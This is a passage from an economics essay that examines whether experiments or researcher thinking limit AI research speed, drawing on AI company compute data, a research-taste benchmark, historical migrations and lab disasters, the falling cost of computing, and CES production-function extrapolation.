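ln H = constant − σ · ln(w/r) + (1−b) · ln T

Research compute drops out of the regression, which therefore contains no information about how many experiments each company ran. The regression estimates σ from how headcount varied with relative pay in years when training runs were equally large. An estimate of −0.10 means that when relative pay was 10 percent higher, headcount was about 1 percent higher, perhaps because companies that were hiring quickly had to pay more.

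The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at x/3 for every company in every year, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote. If σ were zero, a constant number of experiments would require a constant number of workers. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, which something outside the model would have to explain.

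In theory, b should equal 1−σ, but Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the price coefficient alone and leave b free. If b does equal 1−σ, then σ is the growth rate of headcount divided by the growth rate of the cost of a near-frontier experiment relative to pay. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). If pay is constant, these figures imply a σ between about 0.5 and 1. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different periods, and it still relies on the one-third assumption, but it shows how little evidence there is for a value near zero.

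Whitfill and Wu argue that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes enormously. This would be a reasonable test with independent data on research compute. Here, though, the outcome is calculated from training compute, so adding training compute would probably change the estimate even if the baseline were correct.

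The baseline has a similar problem. With K set to T/3, it measures how quickly companies enlarged their training runs per worker as computation got cheaper. But companies may have done so mostly because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them.

It also ignores better algorithms. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If that applies to experiments too, then with cheaper chips included, the cost of an experiment at a fixed capability fell about 3.9-fold a year, and the number of experiments grew faster than the amount of compute. Accounting for both changes lowers a σ of 2.58 to roughly 1.3.

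Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the original findings inconclusive, which seems right. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that the missing fact is how much compute companies used for experiments each year.

### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

Epoch AI has tried to find out for OpenAI's 2024 spending. Press reports based on documents that OpenAI showed investors gave $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

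It then estimated that the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million. The rest of the spending went to experiments, trial runs, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. If all of that counts as research, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for final runs, rather than a third as much.

An error of this size would not affect σ if it were the same every year, because it would only change the constant. But the ratio probably changes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute at OpenAI and, at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Permanent differences between companies would not affect σ either, but these differences suggest that the ratio depends on a company's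 strategy, which can change. The ratio must have changed at OpenAI in 2025, since Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

If research compute rose 10 percent whenever relative pay rose 10 percent, for training runs of a given size, the frontier-experiments estimate should be 0.90 instead of −0.10. A fairly ordinary change in how companies divide their chips could therefore change the result from near-perfect complements to something close to Cobb-Douglas.

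### Do experiments have to be near the frontier?

Better data on spending would not show which version of the model is right, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Forethought argues that improving software increases both inputs to research, thinking and experiment, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic might answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, such as those that take 1 percent of a company's compute, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of these. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress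 has not slowed.

This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but a weaker one against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, halving the number of experiments while multiplying researchers by ten still raises research effort by about 40 percent. Steady progress with fewer experiments is therefore compatible with a speed ceiling. A leading company that acquired a growing share of the world's chips could also have kept its own number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is what Whitfill and Wu assume.

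Sceptics also have evidence that past progress depended on larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared algorithms at different scales. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results, efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier. Much of the progress may therefore have come from ideas that pay off only in large runs. In an extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues write as

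C = min(A, T) · T

capability C depends on algorithms A only up to the level that training compute T can exploit. If T stops growing, better algorithms eventually make no difference. On this view, algorithmic progress continued through the decade because training runs kept growing, and it says little about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a possible answer to this. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to build larger models. If they stopped adding chips, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues also ran their own experiments at fairly small scales, so their conclusions about the frontier involve some extrapolation.

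Barnett added up the compute behind 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their open models. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, needed only one machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no computation, though testing them could still take many chips for a short time.

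However, among the innovations that did need substantial computation, the amount they used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Experiments are therefore getting larger much faster than chips are getting cheaper, as the sceptics would expect. But the computation used in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so these experiments have been shrinking relative to the frontier, as Forethought would expect. Researchers also tend to use the chips they have, so this growth may overstate how quickly their needs grew.

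Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so the totals leave out failed attempts, most of the later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed companies kept secret. They are good evidence that people can often discover an idea with little compute, but weaker evidence that a company needs little compute to decide whether to use it in its next large model.

### What researchers think more compute would do

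Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". It concludes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits AI companies.

The guess is informative about the value of compute, but it doesn't determine σ. If the number of researchers stays fixed and parallel work involves no duplication, these three combinations all turn ten times the compute into five times the progress:

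| σ | Weight on compute (α) | Ceiling with unlimited thinking and today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | none |
| 2 | 0.57 | none |

In the first row, the best imaginable researchers could speed up the programme by only about an eighth, while in the other rows they could speed it up without limit. To choose between the rows, we would also have to ask how much faster the programme would be with ten times as many researchers.

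Inference Magazine goes further and suggests that a company should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than its best people's, because they would use chips that could run experiments. This follows only if another researcher of the same quality is worth less than the chips needed to run one. OpenAI evidently disagrees, at least about coding. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used by its internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

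### Trials and surveys that would measure σ

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Randomising the budgets would avoid the usual problem that good teams attract both people and equipment. Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which bears on the dispute over near-frontier experiments. But a convincing test needs enough chips for a frontier training run, and few organisations have them.

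Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The three answers can be compared by expressing each as a multiple of current progress and multiplying the answer for researchers by the answer for compute. If the CES function is right, the product is smaller than the answer for doubling both when σ is below one, equal to it when σ is one, and larger when σ is above one. This holds whatever the weights are, and even if parallel work involves duplication.

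A manager would need very precise intuitions, because doubling one input alone has a similar effect whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Asking about tenfold increases would distinguish these values much better, but few managers have seen one input increase anywhere near tenfold while the other stayed fixed.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work. METR (2026) had surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, but it asked a different question, how much value they gained from AI tools. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies publish compute's share of their research spending. They consider this highly feasible because companies already track the costs. Several years of these figures, combined with prices, would let researchers replace the one-third assumption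 with data. In a July note on the economics of AI improving itself, METR (2026) said that AI companies could release more of the relevant data, and that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, was not overwhelming.

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a trial from 2026. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same kinds of open-ended AI research problems, with a limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The models and experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI system wrote all the code. To reach the same score, the best expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this saving in compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

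This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some experiments, at least on problems that give quick and clear feedback. Progress looks much slower when measured by the models' final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much compute the models used. Those scores doubled only every 14.6 months. Models seem to have improved faster at matching an expert's result with fewer experiments than at surpassing it.

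The benchmark doesn't give a value for σ, because nobody knows how much more cognitive labour Opus 5.5 supplies than a human expert. A similar set-up could give one if researchers used teams of 1, 10 and 100 copies of the same model, tested each team size with budgets of 4, 40 and 400 chip-hours, and measured how much extra compute makes up for a smaller team. This would be a cheaper version of the trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but with one chip per team it would provide little evidence about experiments near the frontier.

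## What happened when scientists or laboratories were suddenly gained or lost?

Some historical events are rough substitutes for a trial that randomises researchers and equipment, which nobody has yet run. Governments have expelled scientists, opened borders and doubled research budgets, and fires have destroyed laboratories. A sudden change in only one input is a rare chance to see its separate effect.

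If thinking and experiment are complements, researchers who arrive without more equipment, posts and funds should add little output and leave the people already there worse off. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), a sixth scientist in a laboratory equipped for five adds nothing, and the original five each produce a sixth less on average.

Losses for incumbents don't show that σ is below one. Suppose researchers and equipment have equal weights, and the number of researchers rises by 10 percent while equipment stays fixed. Total output rises by 4.8 percent if σ is one half and by 5.0 percent if the two are perfect substitutes. Output per researcher falls by 4 to 5 percent in both cases. We can therefore use a small shock to estimate the weight on each input, but we learn hardly anything about σ from it unless σ is very close to zero. Forecasts about AI depend on the effects of much larger changes.

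### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the twentieth century, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two sides came to specialise in different fields. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

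Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet research. After 1992, an American whose fields matched the Soviet ones perfectly published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields were unrelated. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, a third of the average American's output. But hardly anyone overlapped that much. The correlation between the average American doctoral adviser's work and Soviet research was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 percent.

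To see whether American mathematics had grown overall, Borjas and Doran projected how much the Americans would have published if their careers had followed the earlier pattern. For 1992 to 1999, they projected 9,482 papers a year. The Americans actually published 8,875 and the émigrés 371, so the total was slightly below the projection, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second projection, which runs to 2008, puts the actual total 284 papers a year above what it would have been without the émigrés, who by then were publishing 433 a year. The margin of error is wide enough that the émigrés could have crowded out an equal number of American papers or none. The study gives good reason to think that newcomers can displace incumbents, but its evidence that the total did not grow is much weaker over the longer period.

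Academic posts were the input that stayed fixed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Younger mathematicians became about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their university hired an émigré. Those who moved tended to go to institutions that published far less, and others left research.

Space in journals was also limited. Across countries, the losses were larger where more émigrés settled and where mathematicians relied more on journals that published work from around the world. Limited space makes output hard to measure, because if journals print a fixed number of papers, the count can't rise however many theorems people prove.

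This crowding did not involve apparatus, which most mathematicians hardly need, so the study provides little evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments. An AI that proves theorems wouldn't need a professorship, but it would compete for the attention of other mathematicians, which Borjas and Doran also count as scarce.

The émigrés made up about 1 percent of the mathematicians but published 4 percent of the papers, and they brought ideas that Americans had not seen. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. These ideas should have helped at least some American mathematicians, so the estimated losses may understate the effect of simply adding more mathematicians.

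### German chemists in America

An earlier migration seems to show the opposite. From April 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from German universities, and 26 chemists who had taught at German or Austrian universities later worked in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in these chemists' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

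The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have chosen them with the later American market in mind. In the 2013 version of the study, this method gives a larger increase, 71 percent, perhaps because anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields.

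As in mathematics, incumbents did not benefit, and American inventors with more of their patents in émigré fields became slightly less likely to patent again. The growth came from newcomers. About 58 additional inventors entered each émigré field every year, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields in the study.

The two migrations differ mainly in what could expand as the scientists arrived. Moser and colleagues point out that limits on capacity affect patents less than publications. Laboratories could also grow. The patent data run to 1970, so they cover decades in which companies could hire chemists and equip them. When people and equipment grow together, output rises even if σ is zero, so the chemists' success isn't evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

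The 26 professors probably had this effect by passing on knowledge, since 26 people cannot have had it through their own hours of work. Inventors who worked with them had 8 patents in these fields before 1933 and 568 afterwards. In the research production function, this looks more like an increase in the stock of knowledge, A, than in cognitive labour, L. Moser and colleagues also found 34 younger German chemists who moved to the United States, and most of their patents were in the same fields.

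### Dismissals and bombs

German universities lost scientists in the same dismissals, and Allied bombing destroyed some of their buildings a decade later. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the two losses. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05, and the department later recovered.

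At face value, scientists mattered four times as much as physical capital. With constant returns to scale, this would put the weight on physical capital, α, at about 0.2, but it would leave σ unknown.

These losses are a doubtful guide even to the relative importance of scientists and laboratories in modern science. A department can lose half its building and still save most of its instruments, and many fields now rely much more on expensive equipment than they did in the 1940s.

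The recovery mostly shows that universities could replace lost buildings, so it is weak evidence that good scientists can manage without equipment. Replacing scientists with equally good ones was harder. Moser and colleagues, who summarise Waldinger's earlier work on the dismissals, say that the long decline came from weaker hiring afterwards. Both results are about how quickly universities could replace each input, rather than how well one input can substitute for the other.

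The professors who stayed in Germany provide a slightly better test. If they had been short of shared equipment, the dismissals should have left more for each of them and they should have published more, but their publications did not change significantly. This is some evidence that equipment was not the main limit, though they had also lost colleagues who might have helped them.

The war in Ukraine has caused the loss of both scientists and laboratories. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, attribute most of the fall in Ukrainian research output to the loss of scientists, and recommend that reconstruction focus on helping scientists stay in research or return.

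### Laboratories lost to fires and floods

In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at four million dollars, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a collection of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 such disasters, including floods, equipment failures and attacks by activists. They left out any that killed or hurt scientists, so the scientists' knowledge and skill stayed much the same while their equipment and materials were lost. They compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere.

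| Output measured | Change after the disaster | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −16% | Yes |
| Papers with the laboratory head as first author | +7% | No |
| Papers with the laboratory head as last author | −18% | Yes |
| Least-cited half of papers | −14% | Yes |
| Most-cited 5 percent of papers | −28% | Yes |
| Papers weighted by journal impact, after losing only generic equipment | −6% | No |
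| Papers weighted by journal impact, after losing specialised equipment or materials | −24% | Yes |

The average laboratory head showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. In most sciences, a paper's first author does most of the intellectual work, and its last author runs the laboratory where it was done. The scientists kept writing as many first-author papers as before, so the losses were concentrated in the papers that depended most on the laboratory. This also makes it less likely that the scientists had simply become discouraged.

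One possible reason these results differ from the recovery of the bombed universities is that a department can renovate its building and hire new people, while an individual scientist may never get back a custom instrument or a collection of animals. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, recovered. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that the type of loss was not random, so other differences between the laboratories may explain part of the gap.

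In their model, scientists make specialised equipment and materials by combining ordinary equipment with their own time. The specialised equipment and materials that burned were therefore partly the product of earlier thinking. Abundant AI cognition might make it much quicker to redesign a lost instrument, but replacing lost mice would still be limited by how fast mice breed.

This is good evidence that researchers can't fully make up for lost equipment by thinking harder, at least with the amount of thinking available to them. But we can't infer σ from it. Suppose the average laboratory lost half of its experimental inputs (nobody knows the true share). A 16 percent fall in output would then fit a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.25 on those inputs, which puts no ceiling on research speed. A σ of one half with a weight of 0.19 would fit equally well, but it limits speed to about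 five times its current level.

After the loss, heads of older laboratories changed their research topics, and their output recovered. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the old materials had tied these scientists to topics that were running out of good questions. Scientists can therefore substitute for missing equipment by choosing a question that doesn't need it. But counting papers overstates how complete this substitution is. If a biologist loses a collection of samples from an endangered species and starts publishing on something else, the number of papers may recover while the original question stays unanswered.

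### When money arrives faster than people

A sudden increase in funding could in principle pay for both more researchers and more equipment, but the supply of trained researchers is limited in the short run. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant fraction of extra American government spending on research went into higher pay. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50 percent. Companies without government contracts also have to pay the higher wages, so public money displaces some private research.

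Differences between occupations support this explanation. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about the findings, defence spending had a major effect on the pay of aeronautical and electrical engineers, among others, but not on the pay of civil or mining engineers, who did little defence work.

These pay rises are also weak evidence about substitution. If equipment could perfectly replace researchers, laboratories would have bought more of it instead of paying more for the same people. So the two are not perfect substitutes, but σ could still be well above one.

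With abundant AI cognition, extra money would be more likely to bid up the price of equipment than researchers' pay.

The largest recent surge in American research funding was at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research. A coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, but the government doubled it in five, from 1998 to 2003, then kept it roughly flat in cash terms. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) conclude that the surge and slowdown caused substantial problems for researchers and did not fix the poor career prospects of young scientists. They recommend smoother growth, with temporary funding to protect research when budgets change quickly.

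We can't tell from the doubling how much extra research the money produced, because there was no similar group of biomedical scientists whose funding stayed the same. It gives better evidence of what researchers do when funding stops growing. Freeman and Van Reenen describe how researchers respond to fewer awards by submitting more proposals, which strains reviewers. Some of the extra thinking then goes into competing for scarce funding rather than making better use of it. AI could make this worse, since a laboratory that can draft a proposal in minutes can submit many more, while the budget still pays for the same number of experiments.

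## What did the collapse in the price of computing do to research?

Expulsions, fires and budget surges changed the inputs to research by at most a factor of two or so, which is too little to show what happens when thinking becomes abundant. But one kind of thinking, calculation, has already become almost free. In the nineteenth century, anyone who needed a long calculation had to work it out by hand or pay someone else to. The price of calculation has since fallen several trillionfold.

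### From clerks to microprocessors

In 1909 the Burroughs company, which made adding machines, compared how long a clerk paid eight dollars a week took to add a column of figures by hand and with one of its machines. The clerk took nine minutes by hand and a minute and a half by machine. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) combined records like this with data on later computers to track the price of calculation up to 2006.

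One unit is roughly the amount of calculation a person can do in one second, if they need 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A million units is therefore about 278 hours of work by hand. The table gives the cost for the median device in each period.

| Period | Cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|
| By hand | 458 |
| 1900–1939 | 92 |
| 1940s | 26 |
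| 1960s | 0.03 |
| 1980s | 0.00005 |
| 2000–2006 | 0.00000000014 |

By 2006 the best machines had cut the cost of calculation further, to about a seven-trillionth of the cost by hand. Because wages had also risen, calculation was 73 trillion times cheaper relative to labour. Nearly all of this fall happened after about 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as good as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus warns that the early figures could contain large errors. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

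### Why there was no visible surge

A sceptic about AI can point out that research productivity did not surge as the price of computing collapsed. Bloom and colleagues found that American productivity growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. This is not surprising if calculation and the rest of research are complements, because more arithmetic would have added very little once scientists had all they could use.

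An optimist can reply that calculation was a small part of research, that scientists took on new questions that needed more of it, and that progress might have slowed even more without the extra calculation. Scientists did take on such questions. By 2000, a standard speed test for personal computers included a problem from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Nordhaus remarks that nobody measuring computers in 1966 would have dreamt of including it.

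To see how much we should have expected, suppose that calculation made up 5 percent of research costs when people did it by hand. (This is only an assumption, and the true share must have been much higher in astronomy than in botany.) If σ is one half, free calculation raises research effort by a factor of

1/0.95 = 1.05

when the other inputs stay fixed. If laboratories can spend the savings on more of the other inputs at unchanged prices, the factor is (1/0.95)², or 1.11. About three quarters of that 11 percent gain would already have arrived with the typical machines of the 1940s.

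If σ is one, a seven-trillionfold fall in price raises research effort by a factor of

(7 × 10¹²)^0.05 = 4.4

Most of this gain would have come after the 1940s, when research effort would have risen 3.8-fold, or about 2.2 percent a year. That is a large contribution, but it would still have been hard to see. If computing really did make researchers 3.8 times as effective, growth per researcher would have fallen by a factor of about 150 without it, instead of 41. (This ignores the easier discoveries that slower progress would have left for later.)

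So the missing surge is weak evidence for complementarity, because with a cost share of 5 percent we would not expect to see a surge at either value of σ. The calculation also gives optimists little support, because nobody observed the world without cheap computing. A better test would compare fields that spent a lot on calculation before 1945 with fields that spent little, and see whether the first group progressed faster afterward.

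### What people spent on computing

Spending is more informative. If σ were one half, a seven-trillionfold fall in price would have cut calculation's share of spending from 5 percent to about 0.000002 percent. But Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000.

The price series also allows a rough estimate of σ between computing and labour. Relative to wages, computing became about four trillion times cheaper between the early twentieth century and the early 2000s. Over roughly the same period, the computing power available per hour worked rose about a quadrillionfold, from a thousandth of a unit to a trillion units. The earlier formula for the cheapest combination of inputs then gives

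σ ≈ log(10¹⁵) / log(4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2

This would make computing and labour weak substitutes. I wouldn't put much weight on it, but a sceptic who assumes a σ of one half has to explain why the estimate is so much higher.

The estimate covers the whole economy, where much of the computing power sits idle and people buy computers for messages, films and games as well as calculation. New uses of this kind raise the estimate even if computers get no better at replacing people. Jones and Tonetti describe the same pattern for machines in general, which kept their share of income by taking over new tasks.

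### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus later looked for signs that information was starting to replace other inputs. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines a singularity as a sharp acceleration in economic growth caused by improvements in computing and AI. Its model has two inputs, labour and a rapidly improving stock of "information capital". If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above one, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. The economy can produce more information capital but not more labour, so growth keeps accelerating. If σ is below one, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

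A 2017 draft applies six tests to American data, mostly up to the mid-2010s.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| σ between labour and capital is above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed: but it would reach 80 percent only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio has fallen slowly |
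| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed: but it would take over a century to dominate |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industry, where official figures might miss computing's contribution | Failed |

A summary in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* includes two further tests, which were also negative. Capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing. The published introduction tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near.

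The failed tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by the mid-2010s, but they are weaker evidence about σ. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, σ is 1.25 and capital improves by 10 percent a year, yet growth takes about 70 years to go "off the charts". An economy could therefore fail most of the tests for decades and still have σ above one. The dates in the table are also simple extrapolations, which Nordhaus calls "clearly a primitive exercise", from a time when computers could do very little of a researcher's job.

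### Cheaper communication and cheaper sensors

Studies of particular technologies show the effects on research more directly. BITNET, an early academic network, gave universities email and file transfer in the 1980s. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) followed 270 American universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals. Once both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, they became about 40 percent more likely to publish together in a given year. The likelihood did not change when only one had joined, which suggests that the network itself caused the increase.

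The largest increase in collaboration was between top universities and middle-ranking ones, especially those close together. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers were dividing up the work. A leading department might run the lasers and robots and send its data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. If so, BITNET allowed more thinking to be applied to the same equipment. But Agrawal and Goldfarb cannot tell whether research became more productive overall, because they had no data on inputs and the journals published a roughly constant number of papers.

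Patents have no such limit. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, compared areas around universities that had joined BITNET with areas around universities that joined later. Joining added about 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 residents, mostly from teams that had not worked together before. The average patent received fewer citations, but total citations rose. Corporate inventors, who had no access to the network, did not patent more.

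This shows that cheaper information technology can raise research output without a matching increase in laboratories, at least when it connects people who could not easily work together before. But a gain of this size could occur at almost any value of σ. BITNET also made it easier to communicate rather than to think, so part of its benefit came from spreading existing knowledge.

Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for a games console, made a research task cheaper more directly. After hackers opened it up, researchers could use it to track movement automatically. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) used its unexpected arrival to study how automating a task changes how much researchers produce and which topics they choose. Topic choice matters because a scientist freed from months of motion tracking may move to a different question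 instead of answering the old one faster. But the Kinect was also cheap laboratory equipment, so any gain from it combines the effects of automated thinking and cheaper experiments, and we can't use it to measure how well one replaces the other.

### Digital capital and physical capital

*On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) makes a broader comparison between computers and other equipment, using national accounts from nine European economies from 1996 to 2020. It groups information technology with intellectual property, such as software and the results of past research, and counts all other capital, including buildings and most machinery, as "traditional".

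In the main estimate, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1.19 between labour and the digital group, so they are substitutes, and 0.75 between labour and traditional capital, so they are complements. The published version (2026) keeps both conclusions.

The model first combines labour with digital capital, then combines the result with traditional capital at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.75. AI might create a similar situation in research, where people and machines share the thinking but still need physical equipment. With Jerbashian's average cost shares, unlimited labour and digital capital would raise output about 37-fold if traditional capital stayed fixed. A shortage of equipment can therefore limit output even when computers are good at replacing people.

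However, the ceiling depends on the order in which the model combines the inputs. When Jerbashian first combines labour with traditional capital and then adds digital capital, σ for the second step is 1.58, and there is no ceiling. Jerbashian prefers the other order because it fits better with other work on automation. The estimates also describe whole economies, and the digital group includes accumulated research spending, much of which went on researchers' pay. They support using different values of σ for computers and laboratory equipment, but they don't supply those values for research.

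### How far calculation resembles other thinking

When a computer solves an equation, a person still has to choose the equation, notice that the answer looks wrong and decide what to measure next. AI that could do all of this would replace a much larger part of research. With σ at one half and equipment fixed, making 5 percent of research free adds 5 percent to research effort, while making 70 percent free multiplies it by 3.3. So the modest effect of cheap calculation doesn't imply that general AI would have an equally modest effect, even if thinking and experiments are strong complements.

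We also can't tell from this history which input to research was scarce. When calculation became cheap, every other kind of thinking still required expensive people. If research failed to speed up, the cause may have been too few experiments, or too few scientists with good ideas about which experiments to run. AI would directly relieve only the shortage of ideas.

General cognition is probably also a better substitute for experiments than calculation is. Cheap computing made whole-genome shotgun sequencing possible, but Weber and Myers still had to propose it. An AI that could think of such plans would find more ways to use cheap calculation in place of laboratory work. The number left to find is uncertain, and some experiments may have no replacement.

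Nordhaus points out that going from two pilots to one in an aircraft doubles each pilot's output, while going from one to none removes the need for pilots. Computers have mostly made researchers more productive without replacing them, since each project still needs people to direct it. The history of computing is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of AI that analyses data but leaves people to choose the questions, though it becomes a poor guide once AI can do all the intellectual work of a project.

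## Can estimates from small changes be stretched to a thousandfold change?

Growiec and colleagues estimated σ from fifty years of American data, over which research capital per researcher roughly doubled. Forecasts about AI depend on what happens when thinking becomes a thousand or a million times as plentiful and experiments do not. Forethought calls extrapolation on this scale "truly heroic". Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and Forethought adds that economists use it because its mathematics is convenient, not because evidence supports its exact shape.

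### Three curves that fit the same data

Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, developed a family of functions in which σ changes steadily with the mix of inputs. Let x be the amount of thinking per unit of experimental input, relative to today. In one branch of the family,

σ(x) = 1 + (σ₀ − 1) · x^ψ

where σ₀ is today's elasticity and ψ sets how quickly it changes. When ψ is zero, σ is constant and the function is the ordinary CES. Suppose σ₀ is 0.7. If ψ is −1, σ rises towards one as thinking becomes plentiful. If ψ is 1, σ falls instead and reaches zero at 3.3 times today's thinking, after which more thinking adds nothing.

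With equal weights today and experimental inputs fixed at one, research effort in the rising case is

Y = [(17x − 3)/14]^(7/17)

and in the falling case, up to the point where σ reaches zero, it is

Y = x^(10/17) · [(17 − 3x)/14]^(7/17)

The table compares both with a constant σ of 0.7. The first three rows cover a twofold range, about as much as the American data do.

| Thinking per unit of experiment | Effort if σ falls | Effort if σ stays at 0.7 | Effort if σ rises |
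|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 1.180 | 1.182 | 1.183 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 320 |

Within the twofold range, neither alternative differs from the CES function by much more than a tenth of a percent, and no measure of scientific output is nearly that accurate. Spending data would help a little more in telling the curves apart. If thinking rose to 1.41 times today's level, its share of spending would be 45, 46 or 47 percent, depending on the curve. But the curves give very different results for a thousandfold increase, and only two of the three have a ceiling.

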